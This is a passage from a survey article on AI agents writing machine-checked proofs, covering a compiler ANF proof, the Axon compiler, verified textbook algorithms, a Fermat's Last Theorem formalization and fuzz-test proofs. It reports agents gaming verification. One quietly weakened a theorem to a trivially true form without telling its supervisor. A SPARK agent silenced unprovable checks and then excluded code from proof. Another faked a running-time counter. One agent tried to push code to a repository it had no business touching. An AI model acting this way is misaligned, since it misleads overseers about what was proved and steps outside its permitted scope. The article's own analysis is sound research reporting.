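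The log also omits work the humans did without an agent, including defining the language and deciding what to prove. At the average number of lines changed per task, the 189 tasks account for about 11,400 changed lines. That is less than the length of the finished project, even before allowing for lines the agents changed more than once. The 16% intervention rate therefore doesn't measure the share of the work that people did.

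It also depends on what counts as help. Zhang and colleagues traced each item in their 30,000 lines back to the instructions behind it. They estimate that the agent proved about 15% alone, 30% from a sketch and 40% from a complete proof in ordinary language, while the remaining 15% needed a human to intervene. Their agent looks far less autonomous than the one in the System Capless log, where the figure was 70%. The two projects involved different mathematics, but they also counted help differently. Zhang and colleagues treat a proof plan in the original instructions as human help, while Xu and Odersky seem to count only help given after the agent had started.

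Human involvement also looks different when measured in hours. Ilin wrote no code and sent 229 prompts in ten days, most of them short directives or confirmations, but he estimates that he spent about 50 hours supervising, often watching the agent work in real time. Zhang and colleagues put their supervised development at around 500 hours.

The CompCert port has the largest log of this kind. Wang and colleagues classified 1,071 messages from the expert who directed it. In 951 of them (88.8%), the expert organised the work, for example by assigning files or scheduling reviews, and in 117 the expert asked about, discussed or approved technical matters. Only three contained a technical proposal, and the agent corrected one. Three agents made the first classification, and people and other agents then reviewed it. Wang and colleagues warn that shares of messages do not measure working hours or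 importance. The expert also had little need to explain what a statement should mean, because a port starts from finished definitions. The agents working on System Capless had needed help with this most often.

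## Reports from experts who supervised agents

The agents that ported CompCert could follow a finished proof of the same theorem. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) describes a harder case from February 2026, in which an agent proved a theorem that nobody had finished proving, using the proof of a related theorem as its template. She had worked on the compiler for several years and had helped write the template.

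### A compiler pass and its template

The compiler is CertiCoq (now CertiRocq), which translates programs in Rocq's own language into C or WebAssembly. One of its passes puts a program into A-normal form (ANF), in which every intermediate result has a name:

```text
source program    f (g x)

ANF               let a = g x in
                  let r = f a in
                  r
```

CertiCoq can instead use continuation-passing style (CPS), in which each function takes an extra argument, the continuation, and calls it with the result. The same program becomes roughly `g x (fun a => f a k)`, where `k` is the rest of the program.

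Paraskevopoulou and a colleague published a correctness proof for the CPS pass in 2021, after several months of work. The usual method is to show that whenever the source program takes a step, the translated program can reach a matching state. This fails for CPS because the translation adds function calls that have no counterpart in the source. After a source step, the translated program may already have made a call that a fresh translation of the resulting source program would still contain, so it would have to run backwards to match. The 2021 proof avoids this problem by requiring only that the two programs behave alike, as defined by a logical relation, regardless of which is further ahead.

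Paraskevopoulou thought the same technique would work for ANF and had started a proof by hand, but gave up after about 1,200 lines. She asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, to finish it. The agent made some progress, then got stuck repeating similar failed attempts, so she had it start over and follow the CPS proof. About 96 hours later it had a complete proof of 7,783 lines, compared with 5,294 for CPS. For the published version, Paraskevopoulou counts about 6,000 lines compared with 4,200, a similar ratio, and 94.5 hours. The main theorem accounts for almost all of the extra length. She thinks the agent writes more verbosely than a person would, though parts of the ANF argument are also more complicated.

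The months that CPS took are not a fair baseline for those 96 hours, because they included inventing the technique.

### What the human supplied

Paraskevopoulou sent 114 prompts over five days, while the agent used its tools 6,538 times and ran the Rocq compiler 872 times. In many of the prompts, she only told it to continue or named the next lemma. On the first day she sent one prompt, in which she listed the files containing the CPS proof and asked for something similar. The agent worked on that for over four hours.

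She also set the order of work. The agent first wrote the statements and a skeleton, then took the thirteen cases of the main theorem one by one, leaving holes where it got stuck. Next it filled those holes, and it proved the helper lemmas last. Similar incremental prompting also helped in the System Capless project.

Her most important correction concerned the main theorem. Leaving out some conditions on names, it amounts to this:

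```text
Suppose   e evaluates to the value v, and
          the ANF pass turns e into the bindings C, with the result in x.
Then      for every program k that might come next,
          running C and then k
          matches running k with x already set to v.
```

The agent's first version lacked "for every program `k`". The proof needs this phrase to handle expressions such as `let y = e1 in e2`, which the pass turns into the bindings for `e1` followed by those for `e2`. The program after `e1` is the bindings for `e2` followed by `k`, while the program after `e2` is `k` alone. A theorem about one fixed `k` can't cover both. The toy compiler's theorem had to hold for every stack for the same reason. The agent fixed the statement after Paraskevopoulou pointed out the problem.

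In a few places she supplied mathematics. For example, the ANF pass can give two arguments of a data constructor the same name, as in `Pair x x`. An environment stores only one value per name, so the proof has to show that arguments with equal names also have matching values. She told the agent to drop the approach it was working on, sketched why the values must match, and asked it to check whether the idea worked before using it. She also told it to make sure another lemma was true first, and to tell her at once if it wasn't.

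Paraskevopoulou also edited two tactics by hand, in the last ten lines of one file. The paper's summary describes the work as "without human proof writing", which is not literally true, but the exception is only two tactics in 7,783 lines. The file she edited contained the conceptually simplest part of the proof, and the part closest to the template, yet the agent needed about 15 compiler runs per 100 lines there, compared with 11 for the main theorem. It had copied the whole CPS file and then worked through the type errors one at a time. She suspects this was because she had asked for "a similar file" without mentioning that the proof should be adapted.

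### Weakened statements

One change the agent made worried Paraskevopoulou more than any of its mistakes. The CPS proof shows that terminating programs keep their results after translation and that programs that run forever still do so. The second part uses fuel, a limit on the number of steps a program can take. The claim is that if the source program runs out of fuel with a limit of `n`, the translated program runs out with some limit of at least `n`. A source program that never stops runs out at every limit, so its translation runs out at arbitrarily high limits and can't stop either.

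For ANF this claim is false, because the translation can save steps. Calling a function held in one variable on an argument held in another takes three steps in the source language but only two in ANF. The source can therefore run out of fuel where the translation would finish. When the agent ran into this problem, it removed "at least `n`" from the statement and supplied a budget of zero, without telling her. The new statement was worthless because it was trivially true, since every program runs out immediately on a budget of zero.

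The kernel can't detect such a change. Paraskevopoulou found it when the work reached the top-level theorem, presumably because that theorem needed the missing bound. People will often discover weakened lemmas this way, because the proofs that depend on them fail. But no proof depends on the top-level theorem, so if the agent had weakened that one, someone would have had to read it to find out. A tool like Lean's comparator helps only once somebody has approved a copy of the statement, and in this project the agent was still drafting the statements.

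In the same project, the agent also openly acknowledged the obstacle it had covered up. It diagnosed the failure itself and left a comment next to the hole explaining why the usual technique does not carry over to ANF. Paraskevopoulou credits it with finding a counterexample too, and it did produce one, but according to her logs she had asked for it. The agent couldn't find a way round the problem, and the finished theorem covers only programs that terminate. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a blog post from April, she reports that she has since used agents to extend the proof to non-terminating programs, "not without frustration", and that GPT-5.4 did considerably better at this than Opus.

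Other supervisors saw similar behaviour. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, Rinard (2026) reports that when proofs became difficult, his agent sometimes weakened a theorem's conclusion or added assumptions. At other times it left a `sorry` and argued that a partly proved theorem was good enough. He thinks clearer prompts might prevent this.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that. It describes security software written by agents in SPARK, a version of the Ada language with an automatic prover. An agent silenced checks it could not prove by using a command that makes the prover assume a fact. A human reviewer noticed, and the team added a rule against it to the agent's instructions. The agent stopped using the command, but then excluded many pieces of code from proof altogether. The team couldn't ban exclusions outright,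 because some code, such as the part that handles network sockets, is excluded for a legitimate reason. They still rely on written rules and human review.

### When agents write the specification

Paraskevopoulou already had definitions of both languages and of the ANF pass, but in the F* projects the agents wrote most of the specifications as well as the proofs. In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues (2026) used agents to build verified data structures for a standard library, to translate unverified code into a formal language while working out its specification, and to move old proofs to new frameworks. They found that the expert's role consisted of describing the problem in ordinary language, reviewing the specifications the agents generated, and occasionally supplying a key invariant.

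Three experts did all this in two weeks, and Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that it would have taken roughly half a year by hand. They call their account anecdotal, and their estimate can be read in two ways. If it means half a year of one person's time, and the three experts worked full-time, they did 26 weeks of work in six person-weeks, a little over four times as fast. If it means half a year for all three, they worked 13 times as fast.

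In a related project, reviewing the agents' work involved much more than a quick read at the end. Swamy (2026), in *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents*, had agents verify about 50 algorithms from a standard textbook and did not write a line himself. The agents wrote the first 10,000 lines very quickly, but reaching 100,000 lines with respectable specifications took about a month of intermittent feedback. By his rough count, the result includes 5,000 lines of specification that people need to read.

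Dijkstra's algorithm shows what went wrong along the way. It should compute the shortest distance from a starting point to every other point in a network. These are the central guarantees in successive versions, each with a bad program that would meet it:

| What the specification guaranteed | A bad program that meets it |
|---|---|
| The distance from the start to itself is at most 0 | Returns 0 for the start and anything at all elsewhere |
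| If an extra flag is true, the distances satisfy the triangle inequality | Always sets the flag to false |
| Every distance is at most the true shortest distance | Returns 0 everywhere |
| Every distance equals the true shortest distance | None, if the definition of "shortest distance" is right |

All of these versions had valid proofs. Swamy calls the first "laughably weak". The flag in the second came from a pointless extra loop at the end of the program, perhaps modelled on a check in a different algorithm from the same chapter. He had other agents review the specifications over several rounds, and they missed it. In the final version, "shortest distance" is a function that the agent wrote, so the agent also had to prove that no path is shorter than the distance it returns and that a path of that length exists. Swamy gave feedback on this one algorithm about a dozen times.

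Proofs about running time had a similar problem. A proof that an algorithm takes a certain number of steps requires the program to add one to a counter at every step. In some early versions, the agent instead added a large number at the end.

Swamy's impression is that agents have mastered the low-level mechanics of proof but need a lot of guidance on the overall design of proofs and specifications. In hindsight, he thinks it might have been better to settle the specifications before putting the agents to work. His team also reduced the work of reviewing. Their tools hadn't been able to check that loops in this kind of program terminate, so reviewers had to consider that too. A colleague quickly added the check, and the agents soon used it for nearly every loop.

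In *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) gave AI more of the work later in the project. L\* learns an unknown automaton, a simple machine that accepts or rejects strings, by asking a "teacher" whether the automaton accepts particular strings and whether the current guess is right. When they began, models cited lemmas that did not exist and left holes in proofs, so they took only selected ideas from them and wrote the core themselves, including the learner, the main lemmas and the proof that learning terminates. For a later revision, they used Claude Code with Opus 5.5, which reorganised the proofs' assumptions about the teacher and added the end-to-end theorems that the learned automaton is correct, as small as possible and unique.

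Most users will rely on those theorems, so here the agent's additions most need a human reader. Mascherbauer and Aichernig reviewed every change, and they think people still have to check the theorem statements. That check is easier here than it was for Swamy, because the L\* development has only about 2,400 lines and its main statements build on Mathlib's standard definitions of automata and regular languages, which many people have already examined.

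### A compiler whose supervisor read little of it

Rinard delegated more than the other experts did. His compiler, Axon, translates a small language inspired by Fortran into ARM assembly code. Claude Code wrote all 38,188 lines of Lean in 34 days, including the definition of the source language and the model of the processor. Rinard chose the next feature or theorem, had the agent plan it, and intervened when it got stuck. He also supplied a central design idea from his earlier research. Each optimization in Axon produces a certificate for the particular program it has changed, and a verified checker discards the result if the certificate is invalid. The optimizations themselves have no correctness proofs, so the agent could rewrite one in minutes without redoing any proofs.

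The agent sometimes got stuck on theorems that were false or very hard. Often the best fix was elsewhere in the compiler, such as adding a check that would make the theorem easy to prove, but the agent was too focused on the immediate goal to look there. Rinard would ask it why it was having trouble, look for gaps in the explanation, and ask about alternatives.

Rinard argues that the proofs removed any need to examine the verified code, and he didn't examine it. This is reasonable for the code that the theorems cover. The proofs exposed several bugs that tests could easily have missed, including one where copying a floating-point number from the stack to a register produced no instructions. But the theorems also depend on about 200 lines that define the source language and 500 that model the processor, and turning source text into output text requires an unverified parser and printer of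 roughly 600 lines each. Rinard scanned these parts and judged them "broadly plausibly" correct, but he didn't audit them rigorously.

Rinard's account includes two problems that such a scan can miss. A test revealed that Axon was storing values in a register that macOS reserves. The agent's model describes the processor but not the operating system, so a correctness proof could easily have missed this error. Rinard also discloses that the model treats a combined multiply-and-add instruction as two operations that each round their result, whereas the real instruction rounds once. A program that uses this instruction may therefore print slightly different numbers from those the theorem describes.

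### Who did which task

Three of these projects are documented well enough to set against the eight tasks from the start:

| Task | ANF proof | Textbook algorithms | Axon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the property | Human, following the CPS proof | Human, though the agent picked the algorithms | Human |
| Definitions and statements | Mostly existing definitions; agent drafted the statements | Agent, with repeated human criticism | Agent |
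| Strategy | Human, from the CPS proof | Agent, with guidance | Agent, with human help when stuck |
| Decomposition | Agent, plus a few lemmas from the human | Agent, with guidance | Agent |
| Scripts | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Repair | Agent, except for two tactics | Agent | Agent |
| Diagnosis | Both | Both | Both |
| Review | Human | Human and other agents, unfinished | Human, in a quick scan |

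Collins and colleagues' survey respondents wanted to keep control of definitions, which in late 2025 mostly meant writing them themselves. A few months later, the experts who supervised agents were letting the agents draft definitions and then objecting to the drafts. This takes less typing, but the expert still has to understand the definitions just as well. Swamy could reject the third version of the specification for Dijkstra's algorithm only because he saw that an array of zeroes would satisfy it.

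Mathematicians have worked in a similar way. The developers of Numina-Lean-Agent, which is built on Claude Code, worked with human experts to formalize the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, a general inequality about integrals of products of functions. In *Agentic approach for neural theorem proving in Rocq*, Baudart, Gallego Arias and colleagues (2026) repeat the developers' description of this work as "vibe proving", in which mathematicians interact with the agent as it works. Baudart and colleagues list four things humans are still useful for: giving hints, discussion, building the agents' working environment, and reviewing the results.

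### How much the template did

Paraskevopoulou's template supplied the strategy and the outline of the proof, so her project provides little evidence about whether an agent could have found them itself. Her two attempts suggest that the template helped. The CPS files were in the repository both times, but the agent stalled when she asked it to finish her partial proof and succeeded when she told it to follow CPS. However, she tried each approach only once, and the restart also discarded a partial proof whose approach may have been wrong.

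A second hint comes from Baudart and colleagues, who report that Claude failed to prove one of the 2025 Putnam problems in Rocq but succeeded once they gave it a Lean proof of it.

Templates can also mislead an agent. The agent wasted many compiler runs on the file it had copied from CPS, and the false claim about fuel also came from CPS. In both cases, the agent discovered a difference between the two passes only when something failed.

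Paraskevopoulou proposes that experts should work out the proof for one compiler pass and have agents adapt it to the others. She says this requires a complete proof of something closely related, an expert who can see the correspondences, and a capable model. She considers it an open question whether agents would do as well without the first two. Axon had no single template, so it is better evidence that agents can manage without one. But Rinard notes that earlier verified compilers were almost certainly in the model's training data, and that CompCert's source language, C, is much more complex than his.

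### Hours and failures

None of these experts kept a proper record of their own time. Paraskevopoulou supervised between other tasks, so her 96 hours are the project's total running time. According to the logs, the agent was active for 62.6 of those hours, and her own working time could have been a small or large fraction of that. Rinard reports only that the agent's work took up the overwhelming majority of the 34 days, and that the agent spent most of that time searching for proofs.

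Impressions of time saved are unreliable. Galois's 2025 post cites a study by the evaluation organisation METR in which open-source developers thought AI had made them more productive when it had made them less so. The post's author thinks the agent probably slowed him down. He was formalizing a 2009 paper about concurrent programs that he had helped to write, and got about halfway, with 2,535 lines of Lean. Most of the agent's errors were easy to correct. The ones that took a long time to fix were rare conceptual mistakes that caused no error message. The agent wrote its misunderstanding into comments, later treated those comments as fact, and built more work on them, all of which he then had to sort out. He was also less confident in the result than he would have been in an expert's work, because over 60% of the code was definitions, which Lean can't check against what he meant.

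That was with 2025 models. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) includes a later comparison in which people did count the human time, for one part of a project. An agent wrote a detailed mathematical document, with definitions and proof sketches, ready to be formalized. This took two hours of computing, $70 and one day of human review, while an expert's document on the same problem took about five days. The agent also recognised that a minimality property needed stating, whereas the expert had wrongly assumed it was trivial. But the expert's version was clearer, and the human reviewer found many flaws that the agent's own simulated peer reviews had missed. The agent saved about four of the five days of human work, though this is only one document.

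The choice of projects probably also makes the agents look more capable than they are. People tend to write an experience report when something has worked, and Paraskevopoulou's stalled first attempt is on record because her second succeeded. Xu and Odersky counted failed tasks within a project in their log, but not abandoned projects. One team did publish a failed attempt to prove a JavaScript compiler correct, in which the agents had far less human guidance.

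## Runs in which agents worked largely alone

In March and April 2026, the research organisation Basis had four agents write a compiler from JavaScript to WebAssembly, a low-level code format that web browsers run, and try to prove in Lean that it was correct. After 14 days the agents had written 93,516 lines, but the proof still contained 14 sorries and relied on 17 axioms, so it did not establish that the compiler was correct.

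### A compiler proof with 14 holes

A hole can stand for a tedious detail or for most of the theorem, so a proof with one hole in every 6,700 lines may be far from finished. Basis's agents avoided the hard cases until a human stepped in. A compiler proof makes this easy because it has a separate case for each construct in the language. An agent can prove the cases for numbers and variable names, adding lines every day, while the cases for function calls stay open.

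Some of the theorems were also vacuous, meaning that they held only because nothing could ever meet their assumptions. The toy compiler from the first section can show how this works:

```lean
theorem compile_gives_zero (e : Expr) (s : List Nat)
    (h : run (compile e) s = s) :
    run (compile e) s = 0 :: s
```

The conclusion that every expression evaluates to 0 is absurd, but Lean will accept a proof of the theorem because `h` assumes that running the compiled code leaves the stack unchanged. Compiled code always adds a number to the stack, so no expression satisfies `h`, and any conclusion would follow from it. The problem is harder to spot in a full compiler, where two assumptions may contradict each other through definitions in different files. A good safeguard is to prove that at least one ordinary program meets all the assumptions.

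The agents also needed three days to correctly define a relation between heaps, the parts of memory where programs keep their objects. A compiled program arranges its objects differently from the source program, so the proof needs a definition of when the two heaps match. If the definition required only that each object's contents equal whatever the compiled program stores at that object's address, two objects with equal contents could share an address. Changing one object would then also change the other in the compiled program, and the heaps would no longer match.

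The mistake is in that definition, but the proof would fail in the case for assignments. Once somebody corrects the definition, every case that uses it needs checking again. Agents found this sort of deep failure hardest in the supervised projects too.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Four months later, agents finished a proof more than a hundred times as long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete machine-checked proof that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents, running on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, wrote it in Lean between 7 and 17 August 2026. They generated about six billion tokens (word fragments), or around 200,000 for each of the 29,511 theorems in the finished proof. The proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times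 as many as Mathlib, including some 2.5 million lines of automatically generated boilerplate.

The strategy came from published mathematics. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995, with help from Richard Taylor on a gap that a reviewer had found, and the agents followed a simplified account of that proof by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a counterexample. Mathematicians settled exponents 3 and 4 long ago, so it is enough to consider aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for a prime p of at least 5. These numbers define an elliptic curve, the Frey curve, with the equation y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).
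2. Certain symmetries rearrange some of the curve's points, and mathematicians call the pattern a representation. A theorem of Mazur's implies that this representation does not split into simpler ones.
3. By the argument of Wiles and Taylor, the Frey curve is modular. This means that it corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great many symmetries. Each modular form has a whole number attached to it, its level.
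4. Ribet's theorem then provides a modular form of level 2 with the same representation. No modular form of the required kind has level 2, so there cannot be a counterexample.

Each of these steps rests on decades of theory, much of which Mathlib lacked. The agents therefore had to build modular curves, Galois representations and much else before they could even state the main steps. They proved the famous theorems only in the special cases the argument needs, so other projects cannot use their versions of Mazur's and Ribet's theorems as the general results.

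A day-by-day account, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, describes what people contributed during the run. They wrote the goal, which fits on one line of Lean and amounts to this:

```lean
theorem fermat_last_theorem (a b c n : ℕ)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

They wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the project, occasionally set priorities with messages such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". But people had already done a lot of formal work. The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two human projects. One of these was Buzzard's at Imperial College London, and the agents also followed its plan for the opening reduction.

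### Why the first attempts collapsed

Several earlier attempts at the same theorem had failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, Peng's lab at Columbia University, adds that they duplicated work. A coding agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a project of this size it will eventually lose track of earlier decisions, whether its own or another agent's. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

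The attempt that succeeded used a new harness based on Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group had built for formalizing mathematics. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain how it works. Each theorem statement is a separate entry, or card, which nobody can edit once it is on the platform. An agent can submit a proof of a card, and that proof may rely on other cards that are still open. Chen and colleagues call this a proof-sketch. For the toy compiler, the cards might look like this:

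```text
compile_preserves     has a proof that relies on run_append
  └── run_append      open
```

One agent could prove `compile_preserves` from `run_append` before anyone had proved `run_append`. As soon as another agent proved that lemma, the platform would mark both cards as proved. In the Fermat project, agents were already proving lemmas when the goal's card went to the top of the graph later on the first day. They kept adding cards beneath it until every card at the bottom had a proof.

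This arrangement helped with three problems, the first of which was memory. The cards and the links between them form a dependency graph, which shows what is still open and what each open card is for. An agent that has forgotten the rest of the project can use the graph to choose something to work on. Dozens of agents can do this at once without editing the same files.

Lean normally recompiles everything that depends on a changed file, even if the change affects only a proof. Chen and colleagues say that this forced earlier teams of agents to merge their changes one at a time, and that the queue became their main bottleneck. On Prove2Me, a proof depends only on the statements of the cards it uses, which never change, so a new proof of `run_append` would not require Lean to recompile the proof of `compile_preserves`.

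The third problem was duplication. Every card has a description in ordinary language that agents can search before writing a new statement, but this only partly solved the problem. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess the finished proof, Claude reported that roughly two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one in another file word for word, and that one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. This is probably because agents searched the cards, while the proof files also contain about 533,000 helper lemmas of their own.

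In an ordinary Prove2Me project, a person has to confirm the goal, the definitions it uses and the milestones along the way. To make this easier, an agent that sees only the Lean code translates each one back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the original source. Agents can add other lemmas freely. The Fermat run had less human review, because agents wrote and checked everything below the goal.

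That was reasonable for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the goal uses only natural numbers, addition, powers and comparisons, all of which Mathlib already defines. A false or weakened lemma further down, or an odd definition of a modular curve, could waste days of work but could not change the meaning of the goal. Independent checks afterwards confirmed both the statement and the proof. The final theorem about a compiler offers less protection, since its meaning depends on long definitions of two programming languages.

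### How agents caught false statements

Agents can spend a long time trying to prove a false lemma, even if it cannot corrupt the goal. To correct one on Prove2Me, they also have to write a new card and change every proof-sketch that used the old one. In the Fermat run, other agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early.

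In one of several examples from Anthropic's excerpts of the agents' reasoning, an agent working on power series assumed on the third day that the denominators of the coefficients stayed below some limit. Another agent objected, and the first worked through an example in which the denominators are p, p², p³ and so on. It gave up its planned proof but noted that the statement might still be true. This distinction matters for diagnosis because the statement needs to be replaced only if it is false; otherwise, the agent needs a different proof.

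At 10:10 a.m. on the ninth day, agents found that a statement was false. They corrected it and by 12:54 p.m. had proved the whole branch that depended on it. On the last day, one reviewing agent failed to catch a false lemma before another found a counterexample. The first agent wrote that the other had found it "by computing a case my [review] had argued instead of computed".

About an hour and a half before the end, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. The proof assumed that if r times F equals r times G, then F equals G. This is true of ordinary numbers when r is not zero, but it can fail for points on curves. It also fails on a twelve-hour clock, where doubling either 1 or 7 gives 2. The agent that had approved the lemma rechecked its reasoning, found the mistake and decided to post a correction. Less than three hours earlier, an agent had noticed a similar mistake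 in its own work without help.

So copies of the same model can catch one another's errors, at least some of the time. But Claude chose most of the excerpts, and they don't show how many false statements the reviewers missed or how long agents spent on them. The reviewers also had a fairly well-defined job, because whether a lemma is true is a mathematical question that a counterexample can settle. Swamy's reviewing agents had the vaguer job of judging whether a specification guaranteed enough.

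Prove2Me also lets an agent submit a disproof, a proof of the statement's negation. Lean checks it like any other proof, so nobody has to rely on a reviewer's opinion. Chen and colleagues describe a disproof in a different project, the proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture, a result about high-dimensional cubes. One agent built a proof-sketch on a theorem that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added the missing condition, and the corrected theorem completed that part of the proof.

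The agents handled decomposition in much the same way, by proposing statements and revising them. On the fifth day, an agent noticed that a property it had just argued for was unnecessary for the theorem it was working towards. On the tenth, an agent replaced a hard statement about modular forms with an algebraic version that existing cards could support. Less than a year earlier, decomposition had been a weak point of the agents in the System Capless project. The Fermat agents used a later model and had detailed published proofs to guide them, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the dependency graph.

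The agents were poor at predicting how long things would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. Another step, which they expected to take weeks, took two hours and sixteen minutes, mainly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. One agent made the opposite mistake, expecting a lemma to take days until another realised that it depended on Ribet's theorem, for which the plan allowed months. Relying on such estimates to plan a project is risky, although here the agents could simply carry on when they were wrong.

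The early attempts failed because of how the agents organised their work. People diagnosed this problem, and Anthropic's researchers responded by moving the project to another platform. That decision isn't among the eight tasks listed at the start, but without it there might have been no proof.

The proof also takes a lot of work to maintain. When Anthropic moved it to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repair. A clean build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores. Anthropic published the files without comments because the agents had mixed notes about mathematics with notes about the project. A mathematician who wants to understand Wiles's argument will learn much more from the published papers.

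### A small language with 52 theorems

Around the same time as Basis's project, agents succeeded at a smaller, similar task. De Moura (2026), in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, reports that ten Claude agents built and verified a small programming language, Radix, in one weekend. De Moura, who created Lean, wrote none of the code, which came to about 7,400 lines with 52 theorems and no holes. Each agent was given the role of a well-known researcher. The agent in the role of Xavier Leroy, for example, was in charge of verification strategy.

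The agents proved five compiler optimizations correct. They also proved that Radix's interpreter agrees exactly with the formal definition of the language, and that programs that follow certain ownership rules use memory safely. De Moura mentions helping an agent only once. It had got stuck, so he told it to read the documentation for `grind`, one of Lean's automatic tactics, and that was enough. He had also given the agents access only to Radix's own repository, which proved useful when one of them tried to upload code to Lean's repository.

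The theorem about each optimization has roughly this form:

```text
Suppose   program P, started in state S, ends with result R.
Then      the optimized version of P, started in S, also ends with R.
```

Both programs are in the same language, and the theorem requires them to have exactly the same starting state and result, including the contents of memory. The agents therefore didn't have to define a relation between two kinds of heap, which took Basis's agents three days. The theorem also covers only programs that finish, so it leaves out programs that run forever, the case Paraskevopoulou's agent failed on at first.

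Agents that design a language themselves can also avoid whatever they find difficult. De Moura noticed that Claude struggled with proofs about definitions that refer to one another, though it always found a workaround. It completely avoided monadic code, a common style for programs with side effects. Radix's compiler replaces a function call with the function's body only if the function is not recursive, which keeps the proof manageable. Basis's agents could not simplify JavaScript this way without changing the language that the compiler was supposed to accept.

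### When agents choose the specifications

De Moura's agents proved things about a language they had just made up. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, applied a similar approach to existing software. Lean Squad is an automated workflow on GitHub, the code-hosting service. With almost no human work, its agents study a codebase, decide what to specify, write the specifications in Lean and prove theorems about them. On three codebases, the agents proved more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone's control software.

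These agents chose which properties to prove, the first of the eight tasks and one that people had kept in nearly every project described so far. The number of theorems is weak evidence that they chose well, because an agent can pick easy targets, and a thousand theorems about harmless helper functions may matter less than one about how the drone lands. The bugs are better evidence, because an engineer can check a reported bug against the code without trusting the specification that led to it.

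Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, found another source of specifications in existing tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs, a technique known as fuzzing. A fuzz test is a small program that passes its input to the library, and it fails if the program crashes. This takes little effort to turn into a theorem:

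```text
Fuzz test   For each input tried, the program exits normally.
Theorem     For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally.
```

Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 test programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that exiting normally rules out crashes, memory errors and failures of assertions, the checks that programmers write into their code. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Some had to be fixed first, because a program that can crash can't be validly proved crash-free.

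*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports proofs totaling 180 million lines, about 14 times the length of the Fermat proof, with an average of 750,000 lines per test program. The proofs are about the compiled code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. But all 239 theorems depend on the same formal model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. This gives people one thing to review carefully instead of 239, although a mistake in it could affect every proof.

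Taking the specification from a fuzz test also limits what the theorem covers. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash, so it would meet the specification unless the test contained an assertion about the picture. The absence of crashes is still well worth proving, because many serious security holes are memory errors. It is also much easier to agree on than a full description of what an image decoder should do.

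### What could explain success and failure

The five projects differed in almost every respect that might matter:

| Project | Date (2026) | What the agents started from | What the theorems' meaning depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis's compiler | March–April | Two large existing languages | Definitions of JavaScript and WebAssembly | 14 holes and 17 axioms left |
| Radix | March | Lean's documentation and examples | A small language the agents defined | 52 theorems, no holes |
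| Lean Squad | April | Three existing codebases | Specifications the agents wrote | Over 1,200 theorems, some bugs |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | August | A published proof, Mathlib and 106 adapted files | Natural numbers, as defined in Mathlib | Complete |
| 123 libraries | October | Existing code and fuzz tests | A model of RISC-V and Linux | 239 test programs verified |

Any of several differences could explain why the Fermat proof succeeded and Basis's attempt failed. Models improved a great deal between April and August, but the Fermat agents also had a different harness, a far larger team, a known proof and a goal that needed no new definitions.

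Basis and Radix are closer in time, so the models available were probably similar. One project succeeded and the other did not, which suggests that the task matters a lot. This fits what is known about the heap relation. But this comparison has problems too, because Basis's agents wrote more than twelve times as much code, the teams had different structures, and Radix's agents had the creator of Lean available when one of them got stuck.

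The best evidence about harnesses comes from the Fermat project, where attempts at the same theorem had different outcomes with and without Prove2Me. DAPLab, which built the environment in which the agents worked and so has an interest in the conclusion, concludes that the environment matters as much as the model. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that a strong model with a published proof to follow can still fail when its agents lose track of the project. The successful attempt came last and could reuse code from the failures. Anthropic also changed several things at once, including the graph, the search tool and the way Lean compiled the files, so nobody can tell which change helped most.

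Chen and colleagues compare projects on Prove2Me with the combinatorics textbook from *Automatic Textbook Formalization*:

| | Combinatorics textbook | *Bandit Algorithms* textbook, on Prove2Me |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | 130,000 | 151,000 |
| Agents | 30,000 | 6 |
| Models | Opus 4.5 | Fable 5 and GPT 5.6-Sol |
| Days | 7 | 13 |
| Cost | About $100,000 | $400 |

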